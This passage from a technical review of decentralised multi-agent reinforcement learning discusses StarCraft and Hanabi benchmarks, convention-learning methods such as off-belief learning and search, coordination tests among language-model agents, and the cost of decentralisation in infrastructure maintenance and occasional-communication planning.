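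| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 56.3 | 70.5 | 48.6 | 64.7 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 8.9 | 48.0 | 3.4 | 41.3 |
| Stalkers and Zealots, 8 against 9 | 47.7 | 49.8 | 43.2 | 48.7 |

Four of these six maps are the ones where agents without observations had failed, so they are a better test than most of the original set. Ellis and colleagues had found that QMIX could do well on the other two, the 27 Marines and the mixed army, when given only the time step. Jo and colleagues also tested S2Q on three five-against-five maps from SMACv2, where it outperformed every method they compared it with. Win rates depend heavily on tuning and training length, so comparisons are most reliable within a single experiment.

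### Do the benchmarks require memory and teammates' information?

Outside StarCraft, agents can also succeed without observations. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions at every step. Agents that had memory and saw their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97. Agents that saw nothing scored about 9, because they had settled on fixed patterns that were easy to predict. These patterns failed when unfamiliar partners replaced two of the agents.

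Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, while agents without observations failed. The same kind of network can therefore learn to use its observations and memory when the task requires it.

A larger study by the same team, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), covers 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. It trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory, ten times each, and counted memory as useful if agents with memory reliably received more reward. It also estimated whether one agent's history helps predict a second agent's action when the second agent's own history is already known. The StarCraft maps came from SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the battles.

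| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's history helps to predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks with moving particles | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| StarCraft, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robots with several controllers | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi, a card game | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 |
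| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 |

Memory helped in fewer than half of the scenarios, but in all twelve StarCraft battles. This can be reconciled with the success of scripted play on the original maps, because Ellis and colleagues told their agents the time step. Without that information, an agent needs memory to count steps and follow a script. Some of the benefit of memory on the original maps may therefore come from counting steps rather than from remembering enemies that have gone out of sight.

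The results in the last column are harder to interpret. A decentralised agent's action depends only on its own history and its own random choice, so a teammate's history should not help predict that action once the agent's full history is known. A positive result must come from estimation errors or from information missing from the recorded history, such as a list of legal actions. Tessera and colleagues compared their estimates with estimates from shuffled actions, but shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history, so the comparison cannot rule out estimation errors.

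The measure seems to respond to hidden information. It was positive in one of five scenarios in the original Overcooked, where agents see everything, and in nine of eleven in the second version, which was designed to hide information. On StarCraft, it was positive on two thirds of both the old and the new maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased the importance of teammates' information as much as intended. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only three new maps and the measure is imperfect.

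### Equal scores and different teamwork

A single score can hide large differences in how well agents work together, even on a demanding benchmark. *Coordination Matters* examines this on tasks other than StarCraft, including one where agents choose jobs at different places on a map. If several choose the same job, only the nearest gets it and the others lose a turn. Among 121 pairs of methods whose average rewards differed by at most 1%, 38 differed at least twofold in how often agents lost turns this way.

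The reward gave the agents little reason to avoid these clashes. Adding a penalty for them during training reduced the clash rate by 22% for one method, 12% for QMIX and 4% for independent Q-learning, but changed the reward from the task itself by less than 0.4%. Measuring only task reward would therefore not have shown the improvement.

Measures of teamwork can also mislead if you look at them without the team's results. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots blocked each other far less often than IPPO's but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for IPPO.

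## Hanabi: moves that carry information, and partners who have not met

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom sees everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark because good players have to work out why a teammate made a particular move. Teammates always know something that matters to a player's next choice, and the player can learn it only from their teammates' actions. Most StarCraft battles lack this kind of hidden information.

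The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team builds a stack for each colour in order from 1 to 5 and earns a point per card, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, by naming a colour or a number and pointing out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses up one of the team's eight tokens.
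- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team with no lives left scores zero.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs. Their software lists everything a player has learned from past hints, so agents do not have to remember it. This may be why Tessera and colleagues found no benefit from memory in Hanabi.

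### Signals without messages

Suppose Alice begins a two-player game by pointing out the only red card in Bob's hand. Only 1s are playable yet, and three of the ten red cards are 1s. Ignoring the cards Bob can see, his card has a 30% chance of being playable, so playing it would probably lose a life. But if the two have agreed to name a card's colour only when that card is playable, Bob knows from the same hint that his card is safe, and he plays it.

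Bayes' rule explains the difference. If $c$ is the card and $a$ is Alice's move, then

$$\Pr(c \mid a) \propto \Pr(a \mid c)\,\Pr(c).$$

Under the agreement, $\Pr(a \mid c)$ is zero for every red card except a 1. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the colour "grounded" information, because it would be true whoever gave the hint. Bob learns that the card is a 1 only through the agreement.

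Teammates can still pass information through their actions when messages are banned. If they can see each other's actions and know each other's policies, any action that depends on private information reveals some of it. Discarding a card or withholding an expected hint can also be a signal.

HatBot, a handwritten program for five players, takes this further. It numbers the eight possible recommendations, to play or discard each of a player's four cards, from 0 to 7. The player giving the hint works out a recommendation for each teammate, adds the four numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. There are also eight kinds of hint, a colour or a number for any of the four teammates, so the choice of hint can encode the remainder. If the recommendations are 3, 7, 0 and 5, they add up to 15 and the remainder is 7. The last teammate sees the other three hands, works out that their numbers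 add up to 10, and deduces that the missing number is 5. The other teammates work out their own numbers in the same way, so one hint gives all four a recommendation. WTFWThat, a program that encodes facts about the cards in a similar way, averages 24.89 points with five players.

### The imagined coordinator

Conventions like these are hard to find by changing one agent's policy at a time, because a signal is useless until the partner responds to it. In the common-information approach, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis set out in 2013, an imaginary coordinator plans the signal and the response together. The coordinator sees only what every agent knows. The right action may depend on private information, so instead of choosing actions directly, the coordinator gives each agent $i$ a rule $\Gamma_i$ that maps its private information $m_i$ to an action, as in Liu and Zhang's plans for teams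 that share information.

The coordinator then sees the action $a_i$ and rules out whatever would have led to a different one:

$$\Pr(m_i \mid a_i) \propto \mathbf{1}[\Gamma_i(m_i) = a_i]\,\Pr(m_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In two-player Hanabi, Alice's private information is Bob's hand. To interpret her move, the coordinator needs to know what she would have done with every hand Bob might hold, as well as what she did.

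The coordinator keeps one belief over the true state and everyone's private information, and makes all the decisions. This is a single-agent problem with partial observations, so the standard methods of working backwards apply, and its best solution is also the best one for the team. No agent has to act as the coordinator, because each can repeat the calculation from the common information and reach the same rules, as long as they all break ties in the same way.

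The difficulty is the number of rules. An agent with $|A|$ actions and $|M|$ possible pieces of private information has $|A|^{|M|}$ possible rules. A two-player Hanabi team may have to allow for nearly 10 million hands, with about 20 actions for each. That gives $20^{10{,}000{,}000}$ rules, a number with 13 million digits.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) presented in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds a rule by drawing an action separately for each possible hand, so it never has to list all the rules. A neural network takes in the common belief and one possible hand, and returns a probability for each action. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of hands. The agents share a random seed, so they all know which rule they have drawn. The team can then try a new signal that everyone understands.

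The belief is also too large to store, since two players can start with $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands. The decoder therefore keeps separate probabilities for each card, which loses some of the correlations between cards. It updates these probabilities by sampling thousands of hands and keeping those for which the rule gives the observed action.

With two players, the decoder averaged 24.17 points, 0.8 more than the best handwritten program and about a quarter of a point more than the best recurrent network without the Bayesian belief. In these scores, teams that ran out of lives keep the points for cards they had already played. If those teams score zero instead, the decoder's average falls to 23.92.

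The agents had invented their own conventions. When an agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played its newest card more than 80% of the time, whatever colour that card was. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents got about 40% of their information about the cards through conventions.

The decoder's shortcuts can miss the best joint policy even in very small games. Sokota (2020), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, sought better solutions to smaller games. The method also works on the coordinator's problem, but it uses neural networks to narrow down the rules and estimate their value, and it plans ahead at each decision. It found an optimal joint policy in most runs on two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions. A 2021 paper of the same name notes that two-player Hanabi is far larger than these games.

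### Learning the coordinator's strategy without a full model

The coordinator needs the transition and observation probabilities to update its belief. *Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) replaces the belief with a record of past rules and common observations, up to length $N$. Every agent can keep this record, so each can run the same Q-learning algorithm on its own. The algorithm learns values for rules instead of actions.

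The agents don't exchange messages, but they must all see the team's reward while learning. They also need a shared source of random numbers, so that they explore the same rules, and a way to return the system to a known situation when the record gets too long. Each agent's private information must stay limited in size, which excludes agents that remember everything without sharing any of it.

Arabneydi and Mahajan tested the method on two users of one radio channel. Each user can store one packet, and packets arrive with probability 0.3 for user 1 and 0.6 for user 2. Neither user knows these probabilities or the rewards, but each sees when the other transmits. If both transmit at once, neither packet gets through. The only private information is whether a user has a packet, so each rule determines only whether a user with a packet should transmit.

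The users learned a repeating pattern in which user 1 gets one turn and user 2 gets three. This delivers 0.70 packets per step, compared with 0.675 if they alternate.

The general guarantee is weak at this scale. Under it, the loss from limiting the record is at most $2\gamma^N L/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is the largest reward in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $N = 20$ and $L = 1$, the bound is 164, although no policy can achieve a return above 100. A sharper bound uses the time that the optimal strategy stays within the stored records. Here the optimal strategy never leaves them, so limiting the record causes no loss.

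### Search during play

A team can also improve a policy during the game. DecRSPI uses its rollouts to prepare policies in advance, but Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, run them before each move. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a complete joint policy called the blueprint. In its simpler version, only one player searches:

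1. The searcher keeps a list of the hands it might hold. After each move by a partner, it removes any hand for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move.
2. On its turn, it draws hands at random from the list, according to their probabilities.
3. For each possible action, it simulates the rest of the game from those hands, with everyone following the blueprint after that action.
4. It takes the action with the highest average score, unless the gain over the blueprint's own choice is 0.05 points or less.

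The searcher must know its partners' policies exactly, because it uses them to interpret past moves and predict future ones. If two players search independently, each misreads the other's moves. Lerer and colleagues found that such teams performed poorly.

In the version where both players search, each repeats the other's search with the same random seed, for every hand the other might have seen. When this takes too much computation, the players follow the blueprint or wait until later hints have ruled out more hands. The table shows average two-player scores.

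| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, a handwritten program | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| Deep Q-learning | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

Search raised the share of perfect games played by the Simplified Action Decoder, a successor to the Bayesian Action Decoder, from 56.1% to 71.1% when one player searched and to 75.5% when two did. Facebook AI (2019) reported that experienced players judged the program better than elite humans. There were no reliable statistics on human play, but skilled players guessed that the best pairs might achieve perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games.

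Most of the gain comes from letting one player search. With SmartBot, letting both players search on as many moves as practical raised the number of rollouts per game from about 150,000 to 180 million, but added only 0.27 points.

Lerer and colleagues prove that search loses at most $2T\Delta|A|/\sqrt{N}$ points relative to the blueprint, where $T$ is the number of turns, $\Delta$ is the range of possible scores, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $N$ is now the number of rollouts per move. With 65 turns, a range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 rollouts, the bound is 650 points, far more than the range of possible scores. The test scores therefore give much better evidence than the theorem does that search helps at practical sample sizes.

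Looking one move further ahead for each player would mean comparing about $20^{20}$ joint policies. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) avoids this by briefly retraining the blueprint during play. The gain was small in ordinary Hanabi. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the resulting two-player record as 24.62, 0.01 above SPARTA's score. The gain was much larger in a harder version with only two hint tokens. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces the exact list of possible hands with a learned estimate, for games where the list would be too long.

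### Pairing agents that trained separately

All these scores come from self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with. Bard and colleagues also tested cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together, using ten agents that had learned two-player Hanabi with the same algorithm. Each agent averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when it played with the others, and some agents scored almost zero with every unfamiliar partner.

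The agents had learned different conventions. One used colour hints to mean that the partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play. A player who misreads such hints plays the wrong cards, and after three mistakes the team scores zero.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do better to choose the tenth lever, which is unique, and score 0.9.

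Their method, other-play, trains an agent with partners for whom the interchangeable parts of the game have been randomly relabelled:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[V(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as a permutation of Hanabi's five colours. If one player's red is the other's blue, a convention in which "red" means "play your newest card" no longer works, so training does not reward it.

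Other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries, and it cannot prevent arbitrary conventions that do not depend on them. For example, the numbers on the cards are not interchangeable, so two teams could still attach different hidden meanings to the hint "3". Even so, Hu and colleagues found that Hanabi agents trained by other-play scored higher with independently trained partners than agents trained by ordinary self-play did. In preliminary tests, the other-play agents also scored higher with human partners.

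### Learning without assuming a convention

Off-belief learning, the method of Hu and colleagues from 2021, does not need the symmetries. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but plans for a future in which everyone follows the new policy $\pi_1$:

$$Q(h_i,a) = \sum_{s,h_{-i}} \Pr(s,h_{-i} \mid h_i,\pi_0)\; Q^{\pi_1}(s,\mathbf{h},a),$$

where $h_{-i}$ stands for the partners' histories. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a partner's choice reveals nothing about what the partner knows. Bob would learn from Alice's hint that his card is red, but would still put the probability that it is playable at 30%.

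A small game called Cat & Dog shows why the past and the future need different assumptions. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can quit and earn the team 1 point, signal to Bob by switching a light on or off at no penalty, or lose 5 points by removing a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gets 0.5 if he declines to guess.

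A pair with an agreed code can use the light and earn 10. Strangers who guess at each other's code are right half the time and average 0. If Alice expected Bob to act at random, she would quit, because showing him the animal would waste 5 points. In off-belief learning, she expects him to respond sensibly to what he sees but to infer nothing from the light. She therefore removes the wall so that he can see the animal, and the team earns 5.

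Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has a unique solution for a given $\pi_0$ if agents choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their values. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents, apart from errors in learning. In Hanabi, the method scored 20.92 without conventions. The Simplified Action Decoder scored about three points more in self-play, and this difference is a rough estimate of how much conventions add to the score.

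Repeating the process with the new policy as $\pi_0$ adds conventions in a controlled way. At the second level, an agent assumes that its partner's moves have a sensible purpose, so it can infer something when the partner avoids a useful move. These later levels did better in cross-play and with an agent trained to imitate human players.

### Are different random seeds a sufficient test?

Researchers usually measure cross-play by running one program several times with different random seeds. But separate companies would write separate programs, and details of the code can affect what agents learn. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this matters for other-play. They made 22 versions of a program by changing details such as the network type, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights, and trained each version with eight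 seeds.

Wolski and colleagues excluded eleven versions that played too poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Pairing seeds therefore seems to be a reasonable shortcut. The study covered only one method and one game, Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. The same team wrote all the versions, so the test did not include the misunderstandings that could arise when different teams work from the same description.

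### Language models as strangers

Language models can play Hanabi from a written description of the rules, without the joint training that MAGRPO uses. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 of them in games with two to five players. It found that extra training on Hanabi games could make a small open model play as well as strong proprietary reasoning models.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (November 2026) examined how different models coordinate without first agreeing on a strategy. They told the models to play nine small games in a way that would work with an independent partner. Some models chose each action directly, while others wrote a program to play the game.

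In Cat & Dog, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have secured by removing the wall. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In one game with Gemini, GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that "light on" naturally meant a dog. Several models, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which conveyed nothing. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy.

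The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and switched the light on the rest of the time. The models seemed to expect a copy to find the same code natural, but they had no consistent code themselves.

Models that wrote programs often relied on alphabetical order, which pairs the cat with "off" because "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on". Others treated "on" as the first option and paired it with the cat. Even a consistent rule could fail if the partners read the instructions in different languages, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

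The same problem appeared in a reduced version of Hanabi. The player receiving a hint often assumed that it should play every card its partner pointed out, but the player giving the hint did not share that assumption.

Words can also help players coordinate. In a game where players had to match hints to cards by meaning, models that chose their actions directly did as well as people. But meaningful cues can also lead models away from the highest reward. In one lever game, the models could choose the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or one marked by a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

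Most of these tests used models from late 2025, and newer models were not reliably better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall in Cat & Dog, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of written principles that apply to any game. Their handwritten version rules out any signal that the players could swap for an equally good one, much as other-play does through training. With these principles in their instructions, models consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. When models chose actions directly, the principles reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. The principles helped much less when models wrote programs, because the programs often failed to handle unusual cases.

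The principles can also make agents too cautious. In games where partners had time to establish a convention as they played, the models kept choosing the safe option instead. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, because an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random cannot learn a convention from them.

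## Maintaining shared infrastructure: the cost of acting without communication

Planning the inspection and repair of bridges, roads or power grids can be modelled as a Dec-POMDP. Components wear out at random, and an agent learns about the condition of its component only through inspections, which can be wrong. At every step, each agent does nothing, inspects or repairs. The agents share one total cost, because enough failed components can bring down the whole system.

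Unlike robots out of radio contact, these agents could often pool their information. Researchers separate them mainly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of components. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured what this separation costs. They define the price of decentralisation as

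$$\Delta = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%,$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost of the agents' separate policies and $C^*$ is the cost of the best central policy.

### Four components and nine algorithms

Each main test system has four components and four agents. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and it never improves without repair. In one step, an undamaged component becomes badly damaged with a probability of 18% to 28%, and a badly damaged one fails with a probability of 13% to 22%. Repairs cost 50, 30, 80 and 90 units for the four components respectively, and inspections cost 3 to 8 units. Sending out a crew adds 4 units.

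The components deteriorate independently, so the agents affect each other only through costs. At every step, the team incurs a failure cost of 750 units multiplied by the probability that the system has failed. The system works as long as at least $k$ of its four components work. If each component has failed with probability 0.1, the expected failure cost per step is 258 units for $k = 4$, 39 for $k = 3$, 2.8 for $k = 2$ and less than 0.1 for $k = 1$.

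Each agent receives a belief about its own component, computed with Bayes' rule from known deterioration and inspection probabilities. The algorithms therefore depend on a model for their inputs, even though they learn without one.

Bhustali and colleagues used SARSOP, a planner for single-agent problems with partial observations, as the centralised reference. They compared it with an optimised rule for when to inspect and repair, and with nine learning algorithms. Two of these choose all four actions jointly. In DCMAC, every agent sees all four beliefs but chooses its own action. In the other six, which include QMIX, VDN and both forms of PPO from the StarCraft tests, each agent sees only its own belief.

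The table shows the percentage by which each method's cost exceeded the reference. Each learning algorithm's figure comes from the best of ten training runs.

| Method | $k=4$ | $k=3$ | $k=2$ | $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and repair rule | 22.1 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 39.2 |
| Joint Q-learning | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Joint actor-critic | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| DCMAC | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
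| Local actors, central critic | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| QMIX | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| VDN | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| Local actors, local critics | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Independent PPO | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Average of the last seven | 0.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 10.3 |

The loss was negligible when every component had to work and averaged 10.3% when only one had to. The same trend appeared in systems with two or three components, and when Bhustali and colleagues removed the crew cost and halved the failure penalty.

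Part of the trend arises because the reference cost falls from 748 units at $k = 4$ to 50 at $k = 1$. In units, the average loss is 2.0, 6.6, 7.8 and 5.2 as redundancy increases from $k = 4$ to $k = 1$, with the peak at $k = 2$. A user who trains only once should also expect a larger loss than the table shows. At $k = 1$, the ten runs of multi-agent PPO ended between 7% and 30% above the reference.

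### Why spare components make coordination harder

When every component must work, each agent should maintain its own component whatever the others do. With spare components, a repair may be worthless if a teammate's component is still working. At $k = 1$, the reference policy maintains only the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the other two fail. Most of the separate agents also learned to neglect the expensive components, but coordinated work on the cheap ones less well than the reference policy did.

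Bhustali and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-step game in which two components have already failed. With repair costs of 50 and 30 and a failure cost of 240, the team pays:

| Who repairs | One working component is enough | Both must work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 240 | 240 |
| Agent 1 only | 50 | 290 |
| Agent 2 only | 30 | 270 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

VDN gives each agent's repair a single value, whatever the partner does. In either system, agent 1's repair saves 190 units or wastes 50, depending on whether agent 2 repairs, for an average saving of 70. Agent 2's average saving is 90. If all four combinations of choices are equally common in the data, both agents repair under VDN. This is right when both components must work, but when one is enough, the team spends 80 units instead of 30.

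Bhustali and colleagues also state that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action when one component is enough. Their proof shows only that QMIX cannot reproduce all four costs exactly. QMIX could still rank "agent 2 only" first, with inaccurate cost estimates for other outcomes.

### Missing information or poor learning?

The measured loss from decentralisation may arise because separate agents lack each other's information and so cannot match the central policy, or because the algorithm fails to find the best separate policies. Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes both effects. They did not compute the cost of the best decentralised policy, which would be needed to separate the two fully.

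The best central policy can be deterministic, so four agents that all see the same beliefs could reproduce it exactly, each choosing its own part of the joint action. DCMAC's agents do see the same beliefs, so its 6.8% loss at $k = 1$ cannot come from missing information. It must come from training or from the network, which was much smaller than the joint actor-critic's.

The best policy from the six methods with local beliefs lost 6.3% at $k = 1$. The best possible decentralised policy must be at least that good, so missing information accounts for at most 6.3 points relative to the reference. These six methods lost 10.9% on average, so at least 4.6 points of that came from poor learning. At $k = 3$, the methods with local beliefs did as well as or better than the joint learners, so there is no sign that missing information was the main obstacle.

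That best policy at $k = 1$ was a fixed timetable. Agents 1 and 2 each repaired their component every five steps, at staggered times, and never inspected it. Like the scripted StarCraft teams, they did well without relying on observations.

The timetable also shows a restriction in the study's design, which withheld the time step from agents. The stated reason was that the best policy for an endless task does not change over time. That holds for a central planner that sees all the beliefs, but a separate agent can use the time to work out what its teammates have probably done. An agent can infer the time from its own belief, which changes predictably until an inspection result disrupts it. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from withholding the time rather than from separating the agents.

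The reference is also uncertain, because SARSOP had not finished after 48 hours. At $k = 1$, its approximate lower bound on the cost was 43.7, compared with 50.4 for its policy, so a better central policy might exist. That would make the true extra cost of acting without communication higher. However, the two joint learners came within 1% of the reference, which suggests that it is close to the optimum.

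A good decentralised planner could settle much of this on the two-component version, which has only nine states. FB-HSVI, which You et al. used as a reference planner, already handles two-agent problems with hundreds of states.

### Networks too large for a central reference

On realistic networks, researchers usually have only simple rules to compare against. In *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* (2024), Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues simulated 96 road sections and bridges in Virginia over 20 years. Each had an agent with ten possible actions, which gives $10^{96}$ joint actions. The agents learned with a central critic, but each acted on beliefs about its own component and on the remaining shared budget. The budget gave them a little common information, since it fell whenever any agent spent money.

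Starting from a network in perfect condition, the agents' policies cost $4.94 billion, compared with $5.31 billion for optimised condition-based rules and $6.47 billion for rules based on the state's own policy. They slightly missed one of six performance targets, which both sets of rules met. An earlier version that showed every agent the whole system did not train reliably. The policies may not be near-optimal even though they beat the condition-based rules, because the optimised rule in the four-component tests cost 15% to 39% more than the reference.

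*Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Arcieri, Duthé and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much information about neighbours is worth in Swiss railway maintenance. It assigns an agent to each 150-metre section of track, and scheduling the same work on adjacent sections together saves money. The track's condition is fully observable, so the problem is not a strict test of a Dec-POMDP.

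On a network of 1,016 sections, agents that saw the condition of nearby track had 19% lower costs than copies of an agent trained alone on one section. But on a network of 349 sections, agents that trained together and saw only their own section did about as well as the neighbour-aware agents, so joint training can provide much of the benefit of coordination. The joint training took about seven days, whereas the neighbour-aware agents trained for an hour and a half on 52 sections and needed no retraining.

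### Contact at some times and places

Many teams can communicate occasionally, for instance when two robots meet or a vehicle leaves an area where radio is jammed. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) extends the Dec-POMDP to such cases. Each agent $i$ has a waiting time $\tau_i$ until it can next share information. When $\tau_i = 0$, it adds its history to a shared memory $m_c$, called the blackboard, and reads what the others have posted. Agents in contact follow a joint policy $\pi_c$, which maps the blackboard to an action for each of them. An agent out of contact follows its own policy $\pi_i$, which uses only its own memory, including anything it has read from the blackboard. The distribution of waiting times can depend on the state and the agents' actions, so a team may choose actions that make contact more likely.

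The model is an ordinary Dec-POMDP if contact never occurs, and the team shares everything if contact occurs at every step. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that the model also covers delayed and costly communication. Finding an optimal policy remains NEXP-complete.

Their algorithm, RS-SDA\*, finds an optimal policy for a finite horizon, but it needs the complete model. It builds a policy one decision at a time:

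1. It takes the most promising unfinished policy from a queue.
2. It fills in one more decision, making a copy of the policy for each option. The decision is a joint action if the agents are in contact, and one agent's action if they are not.
3. It gives each copy a score that is never below the best value the copy could still reach. To compute the scores, it solves easier versions of the remaining problem.
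4. It merges histories that call for the same future decisions, which keeps the search smaller.
5. It stops when the policy with the highest score is complete, since no other policy can then do better.

### What occasional contact is worth

The table gives the team's expected total reward under optimal policies with no, occasional and constant communication. Because the policies are optimal, any difference in reward comes from the information available to the agents, not from poor learning.

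| Problem and horizon | When agents can share | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | 75% of the time when both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting, 5 | When both are at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 4 | When both are in a marked area | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rover, 6 | Along one side of the grid | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rover, 6 | Near unfinished sites that need one robot | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
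| Mars rover, 6 | Near unfinished sites that need both robots | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | When one has arrived and the other is a cell away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

The benefit of sharing information varies widely between problems. In the tiger problem, sharing raises the three-step value from 5.19 to 13.02. Constant communication quadruples the ten-step value, and occasional communication provides 43% of the ten-step gain. In the firefighting problem, constant communication adds only 0.09 points.

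In the Mars rover results, the benefit of contact depends on where it occurs. Contact near sites that need both robots provides almost the full benefit, because the robots must drill there at the same time. Contact near sites that one robot can handle alone adds nothing at this horizon, but adds some value at a horizon of four.

In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship must both be present to pick up a patient and again to deliver the patient to a hospital. Each observes only whether it has reached its own target, and attempting a transfer alone loses 6 points. At a horizon of seven, occasional contact provides 92% of the gain from constant contact. The problem favours occasional contact because its designers allowed it exactly when one vehicle needs to know whether the other has arrived. At a horizon of six, even constant contact adds less than 0.02 points.

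All these tests had two agents and short horizons. Occasional contact sometimes made planning much faster, cutting the time for the ten-step tiger problem from 271 seconds to less than one. But on the seven-step evacuation problem, it increased the time from 2 seconds to 33.

Agents that can communicate may not need to send their full histories. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2026) presents a method in which each agent shares only a suggested action. The others rule out beliefs that would not have led to that suggestion, much as Hanabi players interpret a partner's move. On several Dec-POMDP benchmarks, the method performed about as well as centralised control when the suggestions ruled out enough possibilities.
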